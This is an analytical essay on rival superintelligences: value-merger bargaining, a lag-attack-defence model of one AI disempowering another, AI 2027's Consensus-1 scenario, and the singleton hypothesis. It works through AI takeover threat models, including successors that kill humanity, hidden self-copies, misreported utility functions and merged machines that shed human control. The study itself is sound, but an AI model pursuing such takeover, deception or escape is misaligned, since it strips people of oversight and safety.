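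### The values handshake

The writer Scott Alexander called this kind of merger a values handshake. In his example, people build a paperclip machine, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build a thumbtack machine, and the two machines meet. Besides the usual losses, a war could leave the winner too weak to resist a third power, and the loser might find a way to ruin the universe for everyone. If both machines agree that the paperclip machine would have a 60 percent chance of winning, they can instead rewrite themselves as one machine that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

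A merged machine could deal with outsiders as a single party and use each material for the product it suits better. Suppose half of all matter yields three times as many paperclips per tonne as the other half, and the reverse is true of thumbtacks. If getting all the matter scores 1, each goal's better half is worth 0.75 and the other half 0.25. Two machines that divided both kinds of matter 60–40 would score 0.6 and 0.4, whereas a merged machine that turned each half into the product it suits better would score 0.75 on both goals. Separate machines could reach the same result by trading, but they would have to agree on terms and trust each other to deliver.

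### Adding two goals together

The simplest way to combine two goals is to add up their utilities, with a weight for each. If P is the paperclip machine's utility and T the thumbtack machine's, the successor maximises

U = 0.6·P + 0.4·T

In the example with two kinds of matter, making the half that suits paperclips into paperclips adds 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to U, while making it into thumbtacks adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The other half adds 0.15 if made into paperclips and 0.30 if made into thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes paperclips from the first half and thumbtacks from the second.

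A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the reason for adding the utilities instead of, say, multiplying them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derive a version for an agent acting for two parties. A plan for such an agent is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed.

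The proof uses a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis and a point for every plan the agent could follow. The agent can also choose between two plans at random, so every point on the straight line between their points is available too, which makes the region of available points convex. A Pareto-optimal plan lies on the upper right edge of this region. Through any point on that edge runs a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

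The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that both parties would accept the plan a particular pair selects. When the two machines want the same steel, the split under weights of 0.6 and 0.4 depends on how each machine values its share.

| Utility of share x | Division that maximises the weighted sum |
|---|---|
| ln x (logarithmic) | 60% paperclips, 40% thumbtacks |
| √x (diminishing returns) | 69% paperclips, 31% thumbtacks |
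| x (linear) | 100% paperclips |

With linear goals, each tonne of steel adds 0.6 to the successor's score if it becomes paperclips and 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack machine would refuse this merger because it would get nothing, whereas a war would give it a 40 percent chance of winning whatever was left intact. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. At 0.5 each, the successor has no reason to choose one division of the steel over another, and if the weight on thumbtacks is any higher, it makes only thumbtacks.

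The outcome can also depend on a chance discovery. If the successor learned to make two thumbtacks from the steel that used to make one, a tonne of steel would be worth 0.8 as thumbtacks, and the successor would stop making paperclips.

Linear founders therefore need to specify more than a sum. They can instruct the successor to use 60 percent of the steel for paperclips, or to hold a single lottery in which paperclips have a 60 percent chance of getting all of it. A lottery between rivals that haven't merged can fail because the loser may still fight, but founders that have completed a merger no longer have the means to fight. Both arrangements are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem because they maximise the equally weighted sum. Every other way of using all the steel also maximises it, so the founders can't specify either arrangement through the sum alone.

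### Two rational founders, one irrational successor

Two months after proposing mergers, Dai described a difficulty with them in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In the first example, one machine wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but a ruinous war or an even split would leave both with 0, so both could gain from a deal.

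Suppose a successor with both machines' resources would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, or an 88 percent chance of reaching the staple target. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will pursue paperclips. The staple machine foresees this and refuses to merge. It might well accept a successor that chose its goal by tossing a fair coin, which would give the paperclip machine a 45 percent chance of success and the staple machine a 44 percent chance.

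But no agent that follows standard decision theory prefers the coin toss to both goals, because a gamble's expected utility can't exceed the utility of its best result. Here the toss scores 0.89 and going straight for paperclips scores 0.90. If staples had slightly more weight, the two goals would tie and the successor would be willing to toss the coin, but the smallest change in the odds would break the tie. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that the definition of rationality needs expanding.

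That conclusion seems too strong to draw from this example. The founders could hold the draw themselves and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winning goal, provided that the loser could not back out. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) allows something similar in a mathematical model of two parties that build a machine together. The machine can choose between two policies at random before it receives any information, and it never reconsiders the choice. The choice must be final because a machine that preferred a coin toss to either goal would want to toss again as soon as the coin landed. After a final draw, the successor can be perfectly rational, but the difficulty is making it honour a draw that its own combined utility function might give it no reason to hold.

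### Founders that disagree about the facts

Dai's second example is harder to answer. Two machines find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each machine values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different assumptions. On its own, each machine expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from an attempt, so it would try. A merged successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from an attempt, so it would leave the safe shut. Both original machines would consider this a mistake, so they would not merge.

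In Critch and Russell's solution, the successor judges what is good for each founder by that founder's own beliefs instead of averaging their beliefs. If the founder who guessed the safe's combination correctly were to get its contents, the successor would try both combinations, as the founders would have done separately.

Critch and Russell also prove that the weights have to change as events unfold. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

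No robot with fixed weights can give them both this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour. If her weight is higher or lower, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person every time. To do better, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90 percent of the total and gets the whole cake.

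The calculation is the same as in Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence, but here the better predictor gains influence over the decision, as if the two had made a bet. Suppose the paperclip machine enters a merger with a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack machine with 0.4. An event then occurs that the paperclip machine had given a 20 percent chance and the thumbtack machine 80 percent. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.12 and 0.32, or 27 and 73 percent of the total. If both goals are linear, the successor switches from making only paperclips to making only thumbtacks.

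Such bets make a merger more attractive beforehand without creating anything. Two linear machines, each 90 percent confident that the other's prediction is wrong and its own is right, could stake the universe on the result. Each would expect to get 90 percent of it, though one is certain to lose. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. A completed merger meets this condition more easily than a treaty does, because the loser no longer exists as a separate power.

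It is unclear how often superintelligences would disagree in this way. The model assumes that each founder knows exactly what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind, an assumption Critch calls critical. Fearon's argument that rational agents with the same information should agree holds only if they started with the same prior beliefs, and machines of different designs might have started with different ones. If they come to agree, the weights stop changing and Harsanyi's fixed sum applies.

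### Could real systems merge?

All of this assumes that each machine has a utility function that someone can copy into a successor. Dai predicted in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs would coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by combining their utility functions. One reader objected that even a system that behaves like a maximiser may hold its goals somewhere in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

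Dai replied that the AIs might only need to isolate the relevant parts of their networks and have a successor maximise a weighted average of the two outputs, although they would probably have to understand those parts better to agree on the weights. AIs that improve themselves may also end up with explicit goals, because such goals are easier to protect from drift and manipulation. Even without utility functions, two AIs could jointly build a successor whose values are a negotiated compromise between their own. Dai compared this to two people raising children, but expected it to be much easier and more effective for AIs.

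The last reply is the strongest, because it requires only that the founders can give a new system the values they choose. That is still demanding, since AI developers cannot yet do it reliably. If the founders can't either, they would be handing everything they own to a system whose values they don't know. Dai adds that AIs with simple goals would merge more easily. If so, the paperclip machine would have an advantage over a machine with anything like human values.

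Each founder must also verify the successor and make sure that its rival gives up its power. The two could build the new machine at a site that both monitor and transfer their resources to it in small steps, so that cheating at any step helps the other side. Unlike a human ruler who signs away a kingdom, however, a founder can copy itself, and it might keep a hidden copy with enough resources to start again.

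Founders also have reasons to lie about what they want. Utility has no natural unit, so a machine that multiplied all its scores by a thousand would dominate the sum unless the founders first agreed on a scale. Even on an agreed scale, a machine can gain by misreporting the shape of its utility function. Under Nash's bargaining rule, a machine with square-root utility gets only a third of the universe against a linear rival, but could get half by claiming that its own utility was linear. Lying about the goal itself is riskier, because if a thumbtack machine claimed to want staples, the merged agent would make staples.

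A weak founder also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, since its weight in the merged agent depends on its chance of winning a war. But refusing to let its rival inspect its programs and factories may reveal its weakness.

Some AIs may be unable to merge because people control them. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the successor would have to either allow this or not. A merger between machines would also leave people out. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful machines would keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protected human property. Dai objects that merged machines would have no conflicts with each other and so would not need such laws.

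### The treaty system in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how two rivals might carry out an exchange like this. In both of the scenario's endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a common successor called Consensus-1.

In one ending, Consensus-1 inherits the goals of its two parent AIs, neither of which cares about people, though the two governments believe it will want both countries to flourish. It wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to its overseers and the Chinese AI is not. They agree to divide outer space, with most of it going to the American side, and the overriding purpose of Consensus-1 is to enforce their agreement. Only the first ending is a merger in the strict sense, since the original goals remain separate in the second.

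Both use a similar method of replacement. The AIs design computer chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries swap their old chips for new ones at the same pace. If one side breaks the agreement when the exchange is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1, as well as everything its rival has. Once most chips run Consensus-1, it can hunt for hidden data centres, so the two sides don't need to find them all themselves. This protection is weakest at the start, when few new chips are in place and a side that cheats has the least of its own infrastructure to fight.

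*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also uses a single agent, Consensus-1, for a deal that gives three AIs 50, 25 and 25 percent of space. Making enough chips takes them most of a year, and countries shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to keep the peace until then. Even when Consensus-1 is running on most chips, the three AIs are not entirely sure that they have built the deal into its goals. Two other endings were tried and ran into problems, but the scenario acknowledges taking the idea from *AI 2027* and says it is unclear whether the idea's return reflects reality or a lack of imagination. The two scenarios are therefore not independent evidence that rivals would choose this solution.

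In 2026 the same group published a plan for governments to reach an agreement before any superintelligences exist to make their own. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, whereas a merger concentrates it.

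### What the founders get

A merged machine is a singleton if it controls everything its founders controlled and no outside power can threaten it. Two rivals can therefore produce a singleton without either defeating the other, though this does not mean they are likely to. Their goals remain incompatible. The paperclip machine's goal gets 60 percent of the universe if the successor divides the steel, or a 60 percent chance of all of it if the successor holds a lottery. Neither arrangement guarantees either founder the whole universe, which is what each originally wanted.

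## Whether the first superintelligence could remove its rivals

Two machines can bargain or merge only if both exist and neither can get rid of the other. One will probably be finished first. If the paperclip machine is finished a few months before the thumbtack machine, it may be able to stop the thumbtack machine from becoming a rival.

### What counts as a decisive lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter condition, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Two rivals can't both meet this condition, for the same reason that they can't both force incompatible outcomes, and perhaps neither does.

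Greater intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a decisive advantage. A machine twice as intelligent as its rival has no such advantage if the rival can still ruin it in retaliation, but even a slight edge is enough if the machine is the first to get a weapon that nobody can yet stop.

Takahashi doubts that a slight edge in prediction would usually be enough, because the computing needed to solve many problems grows much faster than the problems themselves. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, a machine that checks every line of play needs 900 times as much computing to look two moves further ahead. On this view, a leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure that nobody could outwit it.

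### The lag-attack-defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the question into a comparison of times. They consider AI systems that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves. The systems need not be superintelligent at the start, but the survivors probably will be in the end. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Four lengths of time matter:

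- Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it acts independently and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

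Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack comes at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader removes its rival if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

Suppose that takeoff lasts 40 days, the thumbtack machine lags the paperclip machine by 30 days, an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. The paperclip machine attacks on day 60, but the thumbtack machine's defence is not ready until day 80. If takeoff lasts 400 days instead, the dates become 420 and 440, so the attack still comes 20 days before the defence is ready. But if takeoff lasts 40 days and the lag is only 5, the defence is ready on day 55, five days before the attack.

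The cancellation requires both systems to have the same takeoff time. If safety constraints slowed the leader's takeoff by 25 days, the follower's lag would in effect shrink by 25 days.

The follower is at a disadvantage even when defending is as quick as attacking, because it also has to make up the lag. It survives only if defending is quicker than attacking by more than the lag. Anything that slows attack and defence in the same proportion therefore helps the follower. In an example from the paper, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units, while the lag and the defence together take 126, so the follower survives.

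The simple version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

- The leader chooses only between attacking and pursuing other goals, and the follower only between defending and pursuing other goals.
- The leader attacks, and the follower defends, as soon as it can.
- Each system knows whether it is ahead.
- There are only two systems.
- An attack succeeds if the target has not completed its defence, and otherwise fails.
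- The systems interact only once.
- Each system chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
- The systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. They defend the last with Fearon's argument about commitment, which is that a follower gains nothing from making concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway. This is convincing when the leader is nearly sure of winning with few losses, but less so when a failed attack would do the leader serious harm or when the leader has much to gain from trade, which they accept is possible.

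The fifth assumption fits some kinds of conflict better than others. A software patch may stop a particular attack for good, but a defence in a physical war can wear out, and a stronger attacker can come back. The coexistence of several survivors in this model may therefore be only temporary.

### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows these times for systems that don't yet exist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with uncertain guesses, starting with the order of the three times that matter. They imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence time about half the attack time. Such a person might assign these probabilities:

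| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The leader wins if the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. This always happens in the four cases where the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack, and the probabilities of those cases add up to 0.92. In the other two cases, the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence, but it may still take less time than both together. For example, the attack could take 10 days, the lag 8 and the defence 5. The leader's chance of winning is therefore at least 0.92.

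This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that the lag lasts for months, and a lag of a few days would give a much smaller bound.

The other method gives each time a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table shows the paper's two examples, giving each mean followed by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) in brackets. The unit could be days.

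| Lag | Attack | Defence | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the lower row, the lag and the defence together take 18 days on average, 12 fewer than the attack. If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of this difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the difference is at least 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

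Both answers are so close to certainty because the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time are very small. If they were 9 days instead of 3 in the lower row, the leader's chance would rise to about 0.17. Even 9 days seems overconfident for a technology that nobody has built.

### When an attack is worth the risk

A leader that could win may still hold back. Let victory be worth 100 to the paperclip machine, a failed attack 10, and leaving its rival alone 40. If the attack succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is 100p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds 40 when

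p > 30/90 = 1/3

With a 0.92 chance of success, the attack is worth 92.8, far more than restraint. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give no such figures, but they argue for the same ranking of outcomes. Victory is by far the best because it removes a competitor that might later overtake the leader and attack. A failed attack is the worst because it wastes resources and risks retaliation or a loss of trade.

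The threshold depends heavily on these values. If retaliation made failure worth −100, the leader would need a 70 percent chance of success. If peace were worth 95, because the machine's goal was satiable or because the two had a good deal, it would need more than 94 percent. If failure were no worse than restraint, any chance would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think it may be easier to influence what AI systems want and expect than to change attack times directly. They suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker and building systems with bounded utility functions.

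The follower has an easier decision. It could lose everything by not defending itself, so on these assumptions it defends itself whenever a defence has any chance of working. This ignores what it gives up to defend itself, which is reasonable only if that loss is small compared with survival.

The follower could also attack, but its attack would be ready later than the leader's by the lag (LT). If the leader defends, the follower wins only if LT + AT < DT, so defending (DT) would have to take much longer than attacking (AT). The follower also risks being attacked by the leader before its own attack is ready.

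### Not knowing who is ahead

Developers and their systems may not know who is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty favours defence. A system that may be behind is less likely to win by attacking and has more reason to fear being attacked.

Suppose an attack takes 20 days and a defence 10, and the lag is equally likely to be 5 days or 30. The follower's defence is ready 15 days after the end of the leader's takeoff if the lag is short, and 40 days after if it is long. An attack on day 20 therefore succeeds only if the lag is long. A machine that knows it is ahead has a one-half chance of success and, with the values above, attacks. A machine that is equally likely to be ahead or behind has only a one-quarter chance against a rival that defends. Attacking is then worth 32.5, less than the 40 it can get by defending, if we treat a successful defence as equal to peace.

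If the machine expects its rival to attack, it does better to attack too. A rival that spends its time on an attack has no defence, so the machine wins by attacking whenever it is ahead. When it is behind, it loses everything, an outcome valued at 0. Attacking is now worth 50. Defending is worth only 30, because it saves the machine except when it is 30 days behind. Each machine thus does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so uncertainty about the lead makes peace possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

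Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest giving each system less information about its opponent's capabilities, so that it is less confident that an attack would succeed. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the usual view that information helps prevent wars. Secrecy can discourage an attacker when no deal is possible, but it can also ruin negotiations that might have produced one.

### More than one rival

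A leader that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it has a 0.92 chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. With ten rivals, it is about 0.43. Each additional rival is also another possible attacker, which gives every system more reason to defend itself.

However, it is doubtful that the five attacks are independent, because rivals may run the same software on the same kind of chip and so share weaknesses. If the attacks always succeeded or failed together, the leader's chance of succeeding in all five would be 0.92. If no two attacks ever failed together, it would be 1 − 5 × 0.08, or 0.60. So if each attack has a 0.92 chance of success, the overall chance is between 0.60 and 0.92, well above the one-third threshold.

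More rivals may protect one another mostly by lowering the leader's chance of removing each one. A leader that prepares five attacks at once has less time and computing power for each, and a rival that detects an attack can alert the others. If the chance of removing each rival fell to 0.8 and the attacks were independent, the chance of removing all five would be about 0.33, just below the threshold. Differences in design also help, because the leader has to find a separate weakness in each system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several survivors would be safer for people than one, but they hesitate to recommend more AI projects because more projects also make it harder to agree not to build such systems.

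### Is it easier to attack or to defend?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally, based on work on computer security, that defence will take longer than attack. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that they find different ones and the attacker gets in. When both sides search harder, the defender benefits only if it finds nearly every flaw, and in this simple example it must find all 100. If each side finds 99 at random, the attacker still has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one the defender missed.

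But some flaws are harder to find than others. If both sides find them in order from easiest to hardest, a defender that has found and repaired as many as the attacker has found will have repaired every flaw the attacker knows about. The defender also has access to its own plans and can start early. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that large investments may give defence the advantage, and they recommend that human engineers find and repair weaknesses before a system's takeoff. A leader much more capable than its rivals might still find flaws that they could not, so the advantage probably depends on the size of the lead as well as on the technology.

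Making attack easier need not make rivals worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, their welfare first falls and then rises again. But this result concerns the welfare of states, and a contest between two superintelligences may end with only one of them doing well.

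Distance could favour defenders. A machine established around a remote star would have years of warning before an enemy arrived from another system. Even if no machine gained a decisive lead on Earth, one that kept its rivals from launching their first spacecraft could end up with almost everything beyond Earth.

### How a small lead could grow

The lag is an input to the model. The advantage it gives the leader depends on how fast the machines improve during it, which depends on the returns to self-improvement (how much a more capable system speeds up its own further progress). The table compares three simple cases in which two machines improve in the same way, but the follower starts six months later.

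| Speed of improvement is proportional to | The leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| The square root of capability | 4 one year after the leader starts, 1.2 after five years |
| Capability | Constant: 2 if capability doubles every six months |
| The square of capability | 7 one month before the leader's growth would become infinite, 14 two weeks before |

The top row starts from almost no capability. Physical limits would interrupt the growth in the bottom row before it became infinite, but the leader might already be far ahead by then.

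In the middle row, growth is exponential, so the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays constant. That ratio depends on how many times capability doubles during the lag, so the length of a lead means little without the doubling time. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week.

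There are good reasons to expect the doubling time to be too long for a decisive lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader with a six-month lead completes one or two rounds of improvement before its rival begins. Present methods also seem to have diminishing returns, since each time developers reduce a language model's prediction error by the same amount, they have to multiply the training resources. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the money and people devoted to improving them have grown quickly, which also suggests diminishing returns. This evidence is indirect because it comes from research led mostly by people.

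Hardware imposes another delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a developer's capacity would grow by only about 26 percent during a three-month lead. Factories, power stations and data centres take months or years to build, and thinking faster can shorten only part of that time. Takahashi adds that new kinds of hardware may require physical experiments, and that simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail generally takes longer than the real process. Adding copies of a machine also helps only up to a point, because signals between them cannot travel faster than light.

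A leader must also turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably take more than a few months, especially if the leader had to compete with systems almost as good. If its lead is short, it has to rely on a fast attack. Slowly outgrowing its weaker rivals would give them time to combine against it.

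### The case for a lead that reinforces itself

The delays from training and hardware matter less if a machine can improve without either. People learn new skills without growing a new brain, and a machine might likewise revise its own methods, tools and memory in days. A leader that improved its software this way could use its existing computers much more effectively and run more copies of itself to look for the next improvement. If returns were also high, a lead of a few months could be long enough for many doublings.

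Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of such a lead. A project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and is six months ahead of the next project. It spends the first nine months reaching a crossover point, after which the system itself drives most of its progress, and the last three reaching strong superintelligence. When it gets there, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

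Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff doesn't matter in their model, because takeoff time cancels out and an attack succeeds or fails regardless of relative strength. They leave open whether the probability of victory should instead depend on relative capability, in which case the shape would matter. Bostrom seems to have the stronger argument. A much more capable system should be able to plan faster and find attacks its rival hasn't thought of, so a steep takeoff would shorten attack time as well as widen the capability gap.

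The leader could also extend its lead by delaying its rivals' training. Each month of delay would give it another month to improve, which would make further interference easier. It would only need to stay ahead until it could disable the others. Takahashi thinks such a lead requires many demanding conditions, but allows that chance could produce one. A machine that happened to gain a large share of resources might make its position permanent before the others caught up.

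Whether the first superintelligence could remove its rivals depends mainly on the doubling time once machines do most of the research, which nobody has measured. Evidence from training and hardware suggests that a decisive lead of a few weeks is unlikely under present methods, but it is weaker evidence about a system that has found better methods.

### How close the leading developers are

In late 2026 the leading developers' models are close in capability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations of coding, science, knowledge and office work into one index. The table shows each company's best score on the current version of the index.

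| Developer | 27 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 61 |

First place changed hands twice in between. Google took the lead on 28 October with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Anthropic took it back in November with Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On 17 November OpenAI moved into second place with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

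Google's best score rose by nine points with one release, so the four-point gap between first and third place looks more like weeks or a few months than years. This is a rough estimate, because index points don't convert directly into time.

Other measures differ on who leads. Bogaart and colleagues report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields that include chip design, cybersecurity and recursive self-improvement, while rating it poorly at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's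 Claude Fable 5.1. A company can therefore be ahead in one skill that matters for self-improvement and behind in another.

Developers outside the leading group are further behind, though still by months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that, in cybersecurity, the best model with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

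These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so they may miss a lead inside a company. For more than seven months, Google released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Then, on 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's new model had matched OpenAI's best on the previous version of the index, scoring 23 points above Google's last large model. The day before, the public ranking had made Google look much further behind than it was. A company with the best model could conceal its lead in the same way, and Google at first offered both Argon and Carbon only to selected users.

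A developer might delay releasing an unusually capable system for safety, for commercial reasons or to avoid alarming competitors. If the system was speeding up the developer's own research, this hidden lead could also be growing. Public scores don't measure hidden leads or how well each company protects its systems against attack.

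## Whether incompatible goals make a singleton likely

One machine may be able to remove its rivals, and several may agree to merge, but neither is certain to happen. It is tempting to think that incompatible goals guarantee a singleton anyway. The argument runs:

1. Several superintelligences arise.
2. Each has a goal that excludes every other's.
3. Therefore no two of them can both succeed.
4. Therefore exactly one of them will succeed.
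5. The one that succeeds will rule as a singleton.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3, because rivals that cannot all succeed may all fail.

Step 5 is also doubtful. Suppose one machine wants to turn 60 percent of all matter into paperclips, and another wants to turn 60 percent into thumbtacks. If the paperclip machine reaches its target while the thumbtack machine keeps and can defend the other 40 percent, exactly one machine has succeeded, but neither rules the other.

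### The endings the argument omits

The table lists how a contest could end if each machine wants the whole universe.

| Ending | Does either machine get everything it wants? | Is the result a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| One machine defeats the other | The winner may | Yes, if no independent power remains within reach |
| Lasting stalemate | No | No |
| Divided territory with no common authority | No | No, while each can still threaten the other |
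| Divided territory under an authority neither can overthrow | No | Yes, if no outsider can challenge it |
| Mutual destruction | No | No |
| Merger | No | Yes, if no outsider can challenge it |

Three of the six endings can be singletons, and in two of those neither machine gets everything it wanted.

Some of these endings may not be final. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a period in which AI rapidly shifts power between nations can't last long. The three stable endings it describes are control by one power, coexistence of several, and existential catastrophe. But a balance between several powers might still break down much later. According to a reader's 2020 summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a further technological revolution could give one of several superintelligences a decisive advantage, or they could unite by treaty.

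### Singletons without a winner

A singleton can also form without a contest. Bostrom suggests that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept the same basic values. Those values and everyone who held them would then count as a single agency in his broad sense, even without a government. The orthogonality thesis is a reason to doubt that all possible minds would converge like this, but the minds that actually exist might.

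Conflict can also continue inside a singleton. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democracy, whose citizens can have opposed aims. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity, for example by using evolutionary algorithms, if that served its goals. The paperclip and thumbtack machines could therefore keep competing for steel under an authority that stopped them from fighting over it.

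Several singletons can exist at once if they are too far apart to affect one another. The expansion of the universe is carrying some galaxies away so fast that nothing sent from here today could ever reach them. If one superintelligence ruled everything within its reach and another ruled a region beyond that limit, each would be a singleton, even if their goals were incompatible because each wanted the whole universe.

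### Five thousand years of larger states

In 2005, Bostrom called the singleton hypothesis an open question but thought it more likely true than not. None of his reasons was that goals are incompatible. One was the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international institutions. If that trend continues far enough, it leads to a single unit.

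Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured this trend with an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. If s₁, s₂, … are the states' shares of the world's land, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

For example, four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land have an effective number of 3. Over 5,000 years, the effective number for the world fell from nearly a million to 24 by area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. If the decline continues at the same average rate, a single state will cover the world in about the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) revised the date to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population, and to 4600 when it also considered the size of the largest state. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections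 are not predictions".

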